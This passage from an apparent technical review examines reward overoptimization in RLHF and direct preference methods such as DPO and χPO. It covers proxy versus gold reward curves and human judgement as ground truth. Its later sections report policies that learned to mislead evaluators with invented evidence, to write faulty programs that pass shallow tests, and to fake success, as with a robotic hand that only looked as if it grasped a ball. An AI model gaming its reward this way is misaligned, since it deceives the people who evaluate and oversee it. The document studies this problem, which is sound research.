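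In another experiment, DPO and SLiC produced similar trends with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The hump is therefore not limited to Pythia or summarization.

### How much of Gao's law carries over

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula, R(d) = d(a − b log d), to their results, using the win rate in place of the gold reward. They call the fit surprisingly accurate, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL.

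That quadratic is a weak baseline, however. In terms of d, it is a d² − b d⁴ plus a constant, so it is flat at d = 0 and can't fit a win rate that climbs steeply from the start. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, can fit such a climb, and Rafailov and colleagues report that it fits about as well as the logarithmic formula. The win rates therefore don't determine which of the two laws direct methods follow.

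The difference matters beyond the peak, where the quadratic falls much faster. Rafailov and colleagues compared how well the formulas fit existing points, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

Coefficients fitted to win rates can't be compared with those fitted to rewards, because the two scales behave differently. The formula starts at zero and eventually falls without limit, but a win rate stays between 0 and 100%, and the reference policy already wins some comparisons. Any fit to win rates therefore needs a constant for the starting win rate, which the printed formula lacks. Equal gains in reward also raise the win rate less when it is already high. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first point of reward lead over the comparison response raises the win rate by 23 percentage points, and the third raises it by only 7.

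A win-rate curve can even peak at a different point from an average-reward curve. Suppose a policy earns the same reward as the comparison responses on every prompt, and more training then raises its reward by 0.2 points on 95% of prompts and lowers it by 6 points on the other 5%. The average reward falls by 0.11 points, but the win rate rises from 50% to about 52% because it depends mostly on how often the policy loses and very little on how large the losses are.

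Another problem is that people labeled the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4's preferences in summaries differ from theirs, the win rate could fall even while the policy improves by the labelers' standard. Gao and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using one model as both labeler and judge.

### Different losses under one gold model

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues evaluated direct methods with a gold preference model of 11 billion parameters. A preference model takes two responses and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each separately. On a summarization task, the gold model compared each policy's output with a fixed baseline policy's. The team tried six loss functions, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC, with a wide range of β, and evaluated each run every 2,000 steps up to 20,000.

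The gold win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. The curves for the six losses were similar, peaking at about the same height and KL. For DPO, the points from runs with different β fell on one curve. β mainly determined which part of the curve a run covered, much as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With β = 0.01 the policy easily went past the peak, while with β = 100 it was hard to reach the peak at all.

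The losses did best at different values of β, around 1 for IPO's squared loss and around 10 for most of the others. Part of the difference comes from how the losses behave near the starting point, where each acts like IPO with β multiplied by |g″(0)/g′(0)|. For DPO this factor is ½, so DPO needs about twice IPO's β to stay equally close to the reference policy. The rest of the difference probably arises further from the start, where IPO penalizes large margins and DPO keeps increasing them.

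IPO's apparent robustness in Rafailov and colleagues' results may be partly due to its lower KL at the same β, which may mean that it stops earlier on a similar curve. A developer who compares losses at equal β could therefore mistake a method that has moved less far along the curve for a better one.

A good value of β doesn't transfer easily between experiments either. In a separate summarization test judged by PaLM 2, a Google language model, all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1.

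### Online and offline training

The direct methods described so far are *offline*, meaning they learn from a fixed set of responses. In an *online* version, the policy generates two new responses to each prompt, a proxy picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. The online version uses a separate proxy again but keeps the direct loss, so the two versions differ only in where the pairs come from.

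*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training under a true gold model, an 11-billion-parameter preference model that relabelled all the training pairs. The four datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the team first trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge the policy's new responses. Both policies were trained with the IPO loss, and the policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

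(The printed loss has a target of β/2 for the difference in log ratios, so a larger β would allow more movement. That contradicts the paper's own description of β as the strength of regularization. A target of 1/(2β) would agree with it.)

The gold model then compared each policy with a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. The baseline was hard to beat because it had been trained online with the gold model as the judge.

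Both versions produced hump-shaped curves on all four datasets. At the same KL divergence, online training generally achieved a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The advantage was largest for summarization and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline version, but ran the online version with one fixed configuration. Tuning the online version as well might therefore have widened the gap.

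The online version's advantage is not obvious in advance, because both versions use the same gold-labelled pairs. The online proxy has no further access to the gold model, so it can only generalize from those pairs to new responses.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. One was that online training exposes the policy to more varied responses. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run and reused them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. In random order, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came much closer to the online result. Shuffling hurt performance only when it was heavy. On most of the datasets, then, the policy benefited from training on responses close to those it was currently generating.

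Training on better responses didn't help much either. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the fine-tuned starting model. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model and so resembled what the policy would write early in training.

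The offline policies were better classifiers than the online ones but wrote worse responses. They correctly predicted 60% to 70% of the gold labels on the original pairs, while the online policies predicted about 50% or less. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relationship to the gold win rate. This agrees with Rafailov and colleagues' result, but here the same gold model provided both the labels and the evaluation, so a mismatch between labelers and judge can't explain the weak relationship.

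The separate proxy was more accurate than either policy, but its accuracy declined on the responses the online policy generated later in training. That decline partly explains why the online curve falls too.

Online training also outperformed offline training when the policy simply learned to imitate the preferred response in each pair, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The gap is therefore not specific to losses that make one response more likely and another less likely. Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. In both online and offline training, the 3-billion-parameter policies reached higher peaks than the 770-million-parameter ones at about the same KL, which doesn't support a general rule that smaller policies peak at a lower KL in direct methods.

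These results favour online training at the policy sizes tested, but offline methods may still be useful. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline method with regularly refreshed data is effectively an online one.

### Newer and larger models

Later work often assumes that direct methods overoptimize and tries to prevent it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, report that their importance-sampling method helps most when regularization is weak, where Rafailov and colleagues saw the early decline.

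The early peak may not be universal. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on responses rated by GPT-4, using a modified DPO that adjusts β for each pair. They measured the model at every fifth of a pass. KL divergence and a length-corrected win rate generally increased together, instead of moving apart after the first quarter. Because the method was modified, the result is weak evidence of how ordinary DPO behaves during the pass. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 26.0% to 40.3% by the end of training, but the win rate could have been higher earlier.

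Much of the 2026 evidence consists of benchmark scores at different values of β, which are less informative than a gold curve. In *GAW-PO* (2026), the average score of ordinary DPO peaks near β = 0.02, a weaker penalty than the usual value of about 0.1, and drops sharply at lower values. This rise and fall is consistent with the hump in the earlier gold curves, but the results can't be placed on those curves without KL measurements.

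The best setting also seems to vary too much for a single recommendation. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes from one family with a dense grid of settings, and concluded that developers must tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation objective. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes this kind of tuning for an open model family, with sweeps over β, learning rate and batch size for offline and online DPO. Its tests extend to a model with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of Rafailov and colleagues' largest. However, it reports average benchmark scores, and warns that these are comparable only within a single table.

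The advantage of online training has also appeared outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, with an external "oracle" that scores each proposed structure. For one test protein, online DPO's average structural similarity rose to 0.71 (1 is a perfect match) when the budget increased from 100 to 1,000 oracle evaluations. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The protein result is weaker evidence about learning from human preferences, because online DPO could get oracle scores for its new structures, whereas Tang and colleagues' online policy had only an imperfect proxy.

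Raychev and colleagues come closer to the original design with their story-writing models. They varied β in online DPO, using a proxy that judged without reasoning first, and rated the stories with a separate gold judge. Weaker regularization improved both the proxy's rating and the gold rating. The peak gold rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although not every reduction in β raised it.

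Those two peaks came at recorded KL values of only 0.06 and 0.89. Raychev and colleagues smoothed these values before saving them and do not treat them as exact, but the low values suggest that the policies had not moved far. The sweep may have covered mainly the rising part of a curve, and it does not establish a safe limit on KL.

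## Why do methods without a separate reward model overoptimize?

DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute the policy's decline to DPO's loss, which compares the probabilities of two responses but doesn't constrain their sum. Training can therefore move probability to responses that nobody has compared.

### Where the implicit reward comes from

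For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = average over y from π of [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The implicit reward comes from the formula for the policy that maximizes this, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, write r(y) as β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. The reference policy then cancels out:

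J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best policy is π*.

A separate reward model can give a strange response too high a reward without any effect until the policy starts to write that response. In DPO, however, the implicit reward is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so raising a response's reward means raising the probability that the policy writes it. Because probabilities add up to 1, if training lowers the implicit reward for the responses in the data, it must raise it for some others.

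### A loss with many solutions

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens. The 92,000 pairs in the Reddit summarization data contain at most 184,000 of them. For each pair, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log ratios. If a policy halves the probability of every compared response to a prompt, neither these differences nor the loss changes. The freed probability can go to any response outside the data.

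Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt, three possible responses and two contradictory labels. One label prefers y₁ to y₂ and the other prefers y₂ to y₁. If m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the DPO loss is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m),

which is smallest at m = 0. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, every policy that also does so reaches this minimum. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) are equally good, although the second policy mostly writes y₃, which appears in no comparison.

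The paper also lists (0, 0, 1) as a solution. This holds only as a limit, because the margin there would be the difference between two logarithms of zero, which is undefined. But (δ, δ, 1 − 2δ) minimizes the loss for every positive δ up to one half, so a policy that minimizes the loss can be arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1).

Even without contradictory labels, the loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to unlabelled responses. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the probability, the only label prefers y₁ to y₂, and the loss is IPO's with β = 1. The loss is zero whenever y₁ is e times as probable as y₂. Both (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.073, 0.027, 0.9) satisfy this, and in the second policy even the preferred response is much less probable than under the reference policy. DPO has no finite minimum here because a larger margin always lowers its loss,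 but at any given margin its loss also leaves the third response's probability undetermined.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise concludes that DPO guarantees only a relative improvement of the preferred response over the rejected one, and that the outcome depends heavily on the starting model. In its experiment, a third response that was already probable after supervised fine-tuning gained probability during DPO.

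### Does training find the bad solutions?

The argument so far proves that bad solutions exist, but training need not reach them. In the three-response example, training starts at the reference policy, where the margin and the total gradient are both zero, so the policy would not change.

A consistent label doesn't automatically cause trouble either. If the policy were a table with a separate adjustable score for each response, converted to probabilities by a softmax, a DPO step on one pair would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave all other scores alone. The preferred response would always become more probable. In a neural network, however, responses share weights, so an update on two responses can also change the scores of many others.

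*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) observed such side effects in language models. In its simplest experiments, the training data was one prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, each a single token such as "Yes" or "No". The preferred token's probability fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96. When the two tokens had similar meanings, the probability often went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one. The paper found similar results with IPO and with models without supervised fine-tuning. Training can therefore find bad solutions even when the data has only one label, and so no contradictions.

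Rafailov and colleagues built a toy task in which they could track the probability of every possible sequence. The policy starts at the root of a tree and makes three choices in a row, much as a language model picks one token after another. Each choice has three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent neural network on three demonstrations, then on a single preference between two of them. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

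All three methods tended to shift a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the preference pair, and the probability of the two compared sequences could fall sharply. The trends were similar for every β, but the runs were noisy. In one DPO run, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repetitions of the DPO experiment split the probability differently. Such variation is expected if the loss has many solutions and chance helps select among them.

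The toy task has no gold reward, so it can show that probability shifts but not that quality falls. Language models normally shift probability this way too, since almost everything they write is absent from their preference data. A policy can only improve by making some of those unseen responses more probable, and Rafailov and colleagues accept that a little extrapolation may be necessary. Their argument explains why the loss can't stop a decline in quality, but it doesn't predict when the decline will start.

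Comparisons also leave a separate reward model's scores for unseen responses undetermined. But reinforcement learning then samples responses from the current policy and applies a KL penalty to them. With a uniform reference policy, putting all the probability on y₃ gives a KL divergence of ln 3, or 1.1 nats. The offline loss doesn't penalize this shift because it never evaluates y₃.

### Errors passed back from unseen tokens

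Rafailov and colleagues also offer a token-level explanation in an appendix. DPO can be interpreted as assigning each partial response a value that depends on the values of all its possible continuations. Some of these continuations never occur in the data, so errors in their values can spread back to earlier tokens. This problem is well known in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

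If the continuations have values v and reference probabilities p, the value of the partial response is

β log(sum of p × exp(v/β)).

This is close to the average of v when β is large and approaches the maximum as β shrinks. Suppose a partial response has two possible continuations. One occurs in the data and has a value of 0 and a reference probability of 90%, and training has wrongly given the other, unseen continuation a value of 1. The partial response is then worth 0.16 at β = 1, 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.98 at β = 0.01, so the overrated continuation almost completely determines the result when β is small.

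This could explain why policies with a small β deteriorate most, and why a policy can classify held-out pairs well but write poor responses. Classifying a pair involves only the two given responses, while writing depends on the value of every token the policy might choose. The appendix gives this as an interpretation and doesn't test it.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Adding a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred responses probable would fix the three-response example, where each label marks a different response as preferred. The term would select (0.5, 0.5, 0) from all the tied solutions. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that such a term isn't enough in general. They argue that DPO's KL penalty is too weak, and replace it with a stricter one.

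The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence is, apart from constants, the average of the ratio itself. Suppose one response makes up 1% of the policy's output and is 1,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. That response adds 0.07 to the KL divergence but 10 to the average ratio.

The average ratio also limits how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves. Let e(y) be the error on response y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

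average of |e| under π ≤ √(average of π/π_ref under π × average of e² under π_ref).

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 under the reference policy, a policy with an average ratio of 4 has an average error of at most 0.2. With an average ratio of 100, the average error is at most 1. Penalizing this ratio therefore discourages the policy from favoring responses that the data barely cover.

The new method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss:

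−log σ(β φ(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β φ(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))), with φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses φ(z) = log z, and χPO adds a z term that comes from the chi-squared penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, which would make it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. χPO also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range.

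Under a KL penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 11 instead of 22,000.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. A safe response makes up half of the reference policy's output and has a true reward of 0.5. A worthless one makes up 40%. Two rare responses make up 5% each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Ten comparisons involve 20 responses, and there is a 12% chance that they include neither rare response. The data then can't reveal which of the two is good. If the learner picks the wrong one, the two methods produce these policies:

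| Policy | Safe response | Overrated response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |
| DPO, β = 0.55 | 62% | 15% | 0.34 |
| χPO, β = 0.15 | 73% | 19% | 0.37 |

The last two rows use roughly the best β for each method. DPO does far worse than χPO at equal β, but a well-chosen β brings it close to χPO here. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that in some problems no β makes DPO work well. They also prove that, with enough comparisons, χPO's policy does almost as well as any policy whose responses the reference policy covers well. This guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and bounded implicit rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

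χPO does not remove the tie in the three-response example. If y₁ and y₂ have equal ratios, their margin is zero under either φ, however much probability has gone to y₃. The method limits how strongly a mistaken reward can concentrate the policy, but its loss still says nothing directly about uncompared responses.

In the experiment, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters trained on the Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The win rates at the end of training, averaged over three seeds, were:

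| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO clearly delays the fall. In a run of two passes, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then got worse, while χPO kept improving and levelled off during the second pass. It still lost ground after four passes at β = 0.05. There is little evidence of a higher peak, since the best win rates in the table differ by less than their standard errors.

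χPO also kept KL much lower at the same β, which is partly a matter of units. Near the starting point, φ changes twice as fast as the logarithm, so χPO at a given β acts like DPO at twice that β. The table doesn't compare the methods at equal KL.

### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen and colleagues examine how well the direct loss imitates a KL penalty. For small margins, the loss is approximately the sum of a term that pushes the two responses apart and a squared-margin term that holds them together. If both responses came from the current policy, the squared term would change the weights in the same direction as a KL penalty. But offline pairs come from the reference policy, so the squared term imitates the KL penalty less well as the current policy moves away from the reference.

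They measured this in a small problem with four possible responses, comparing the gradient of the squared term with the gradient of the true KL divergence. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but could point in opposite directions when β was small, which lets the policy move further.

The repair multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

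This weighting is *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. Pairs that the current policy is likely to generate count for more, and unlikely pairs count for less. The weights made the two gradients agree at every β in the small problem.

Multiplying probabilities over many tokens can produce extreme weights, so Nguyen and colleagues cap w. (The printed formula takes the maximum of w and the cap, but it should take the minimum to match the description.) The cap doesn't prevent very small weights. If training makes every token in two 50-token responses 5% less probable, w falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the pair has almost no further influence.

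This creates a form of automatic early stopping. If the policy moves away from the responses in the data, their weights shrink and training slows. The average ratio fell during the experiments. The weights can't correct a policy that has already moved to bad responses outside the data, because no pair contains those responses, but they can stop training on the existing pairs from moving it further.

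To test the method, Nguyen and colleagues trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training pairs and later compared the policy's summaries with the preferred ones in the data. Each run made two passes over the training data.

At β = 0.01, the win rates of DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as KL grew. The supervised term described above did not prevent this. χPO avoided the decline, which supports Huang and colleagues' result with a different model and judge. Importance-sampled DPO also avoided it within two passes at this setting by keeping KL small, stopping at a d of about 5.5, or a KL of 30 nats.

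At β = 0.1, importance-sampled DPO moved further in KL than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate, so its gain doesn't come only from staying close to the reference policy. The method apparently also raises the peak. Win rates were highest, at about 92%, with a moderate cap of roughly e, or 2.7.

The advantage was smaller on dialogue. After one pass at β = 0.05 on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the results were:

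| Method | Win rate by reward model | Win rate by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| Importance-sampled DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

Importance-sampled DPO scored about three points higher than DPO with both judges, the reward model and GPT-4. The length-corrected version scored higher than DPO with the reward model but much lower with GPT-4, so a gain with only one judge would be weak evidence.

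### A separate penalty for each pair

Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO keeps the DPO loss but lets the penalty strength β vary between pairs. For each pair, it estimates whether a slightly weaker or stronger penalty would help the policy distinguish the two responses.

Training a new policy for every β would be far too expensive, but the closed-form solution provides a shortcut. For the best policy, log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β minus a constant, so dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies the log ratio by 1 + ε, apart from the constant. ε-DPO applies this approximately to each token. If f is the current policy's vector of token scores and f_ref is the reference policy's, the estimated scores are

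(1 + ε) f − ε f_ref for a penalty of β/(1 + ε),

(1 − ε) f + ε f_ref for a penalty of β/(1 − ε).

DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the estimate needs no extra run of either model. The method then compares log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] at the three penalties. If this log-ratio rises steadily as the penalty weakens, β becomes β/(1 + ε) for that pair. If the log-ratio rises steadily as the penalty strengthens, β becomes β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average of these β values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

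Pairs that received a larger β tended to have smaller implicit reward margins, which means the policy's implicit reward separated the preferred response from the rejected one less clearly. A larger β also increases a pair's gradient in the DPO loss, so the method puts more emphasis on these pairs.

This addresses the under-constrained loss only indirectly. The loss for a pair still depends only on the difference between two log ratios, whatever β the pair receives. In the three-response example, changing β for each pair rules out none of the solutions.

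ε-DPO nevertheless scored higher than DPO on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of answers to general instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 40.3% with DPO to 46.4% with ε-DPO for Llama 3 8B, and from 26.8% to 35.6% for Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the gains were 4.1 points for Llama and 0.9 points for Mistral. Lee and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning DPO, so small differences in training could account for part of the gains.

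A more relevant test plots win rate against KL. The team trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, starting from four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5, and judged their responses with PairRM, a model that ranks pairs of responses. Within this range of β, ε-DPO reached a higher peak win rate than DPO. It also reached a given win rate at a lower KL than TR-DPO, a method that periodically updates the reference policy.

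In the Llama runs, a larger ε made both KL and the win rate grow faster, so ε-DPO does not work by keeping KL small. The win rate did not clearly fall during the single training pass, so these runs can't show whether ε-DPO delays a fall.

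## Can a large reward model stand in for human judgement?

Most of the curves so far use a model's score as the ground truth. If people would score the same responses differently, the real peak may be elsewhere on the curve.

A policy's training reward can differ from what people want in two ways. One is the proxy-gold gap, which the experiments measure at every point of a curve. The other is *gold error*, the difference between the gold reward and what people want. An experiment can't measure gold error if the gold model supplies both the labels and the scores.

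Part of the gold model's error comes from its human labels, because labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that their results might not carry over to real training, because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

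### How shared errors hide the fall

Positively correlated errors make the measured gap between proxy and gold scores smaller than the real gap between proxy scores and human reward. Suppose each model's score is the reward that people would give plus an error. The two models' errors have the same variance, a correlation of ρ, and no dependence on the human reward. If all these quantities are jointly normal, then when the proxy overrates a set of responses by an average of one point, the gold model overrates them by an average of ρ points. The measured gap is therefore 1 − ρ points, while the real gap is one point. With ρ = 0.7, the measured gap is 30% of the real one.

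Shared errors can shift the peak even more. Take an invented best-of-n example in which the human reward is d(1 − 0.2d) and the proxy reward is d, so the proxy overrates the selected responses by 0.2d². The gold curve then depends on how much of that error the gold model shares:

| Share of the proxy's error that the gold model also makes | KL at the gold peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at n = 60,000 |
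|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| A quarter | 11.1 nats | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| Half | 25 nats | 2.50 | 2.16 |
| All | no peak | no peak | 3.16 |

If the gold model shares half of the proxy's error, the gold reward curve is still rising at 60,000 samples, although people's opinion of the responses peaked at about 1,400.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition, but the proxy still has to extrapolate from gold labels to responses unlike the labelled ones. The proxies and the gold model are all GPT-3-style networks, so a proxy may extrapolate more like the gold model than like a person. If so, overoptimization would begin sooner with a proxy trained on human labels than the synthetic curve suggests. This fits the published version's warning that the synthetic setting gives only a lower bound on overoptimization.

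Errors in the gold model can also exaggerate the fall. If optimization makes answers longer and people prefer them that way, a gold model that underrates long answers would show a decline that human ratings would not. Only errors that the gold model shares with the proxy reliably hide the fall.

### Curves with people as judges

Stiennon and colleagues drew their summarization curve from labelers' judgements rather than a gold model's scores, and it rises and falls like the later synthetic curves. They trained the policies against an early version of their reward model, and one policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats.

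The researchers trained these labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Careless rating is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

In the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimize summaries against either their reward models or ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The rate at which people preferred the summaries peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level. The better proxy therefore gave a later and higher peak in human preference. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern with larger reward models, using a gold model in place of human judgement.

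Their results also show why a reward model can seem a better substitute for people than it is. On summaries of news articles, their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model's bias towards length barely affects its average agreement, but a policy can exploit it by writing longer summaries, and a gold model with the same bias would give those summaries higher scores.

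### Human and simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human labels with two kinds of simulated labels. They fine-tuned Meta's open LLaMA 7B model to follow instructions and collected comparisons of its responses to 10,000 instructions. The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. For the main simulation, the team prompted several language models in different ways to create 13 artificial annotators, then flipped a quarter of their labels at random. The simpler simulation used one GPT-4 prompt for every label.

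The team then optimized against a reward model trained on each set of labels, using PPO, best-of-n and *expert iteration*, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n responses. Annotators of the same kind judged the results by comparing them with responses from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. (The artificial annotators judged without the random flips.) To measure how variable the labels were, the team calculated how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others:

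| Source of the labels | Variability | Win rate as the proxy reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Rises, then falls |
| 13 artificial annotators with flipped labels | 0.43 | Rises, then falls |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | Rises without a fall |

GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%), but this was not enough to reproduce the human curve. Best-of-n with 1,024 samples also scored much higher than PPO with GPT-4 as the judge, whereas people preferred PPO.

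Dubois and colleagues suspect that variable labels cause overoptimization by making the reward model worse. This is plausible because random errors remove a lot of information. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, each label carries at most 0.19 bits instead of 1, so a noisy dataset is equivalent to a much smaller clean one. In a further test, overoptimization seemed to appear with random label flips alone, but it was strongest when the team combined the flips with the 13 annotators.

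But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled every pair consistently and the gold reward still fell. Gao and colleagues also used proxies smaller than the gold model and drew up to about 60 times as many samples as AlpacaFarm did. The GPT-4 curve might also have fallen with a weaker proxy or more optimization.

AlpacaFarm also changed the labels and the judge together. The missing fall could mean that consistent labels produced a better proxy, or that the proxy and GPT-4 had similar faults. To separate these explanations, people would have to judge a whole series of policies trained on GPT-4's labels. Dubois and colleagues had people judge one such policy:

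| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 44% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| PPO on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Training on the GPT-4 labels improved the policy by human standards, so at least part of the rise in that curve was genuine. The noisy simulation reproduced the human curve better, but people liked the policy trained with it no more than the starting model. An annotator that is good for studying overoptimization may therefore be a poor choice for training a product.

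### When people are a flawed gold standard

Human judgement can contain the same kind of error as a gold model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval with correctness on two difficult tasks. In the first, a policy answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, which people had three minutes to judge. In the second, it wrote Python programs, and people had ten minutes to judge each one.

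The team trained policies with PPO and asked people to rate outputs from before and after training. For the questions, they tried a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes:

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate before training | Human error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
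| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. The policies learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

The programming task shows how closely a proxy can reproduce the faults in human judgement. The evaluators usually tried a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, close to the 0.63 between two people's ratings. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human ratings. A curve with human approval as gold would therefore have shown a gain that did not appear in correctness.

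The experiment shows that the value of human ratings as a gold standard depends on the task. In a few minutes, a labeler can check a short summary against a Reddit post more easily than they can check a program or a long passage. The experiment has only two points per setting, so it doesn't show where a human-rated curve would peak.

### Splitting the human comparisons in half

A cheaper way to test a reward model is to train a second one on different human comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies against the models from one half and scored those policies with the models from the other.

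The team trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One experiment trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and another trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. Scores from the training reward model and the held-out reward model agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the held-out model giving the lower score. Small reward models were less robust, and policies trained against them eventually scored poorly on the largest one.

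The held-out model has never guided the policy, but it is not independent of the model that did, because both learned from the same group of crowdworkers judging similar responses. If the crowdworkers consistently favoured confident answers, both models would learn that preference. The split therefore mainly measures errors that depend on which comparisons each reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues accept that correlated failures make the test inconclusive. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two models also shared their pretraining data, so the test may understate overoptimization.

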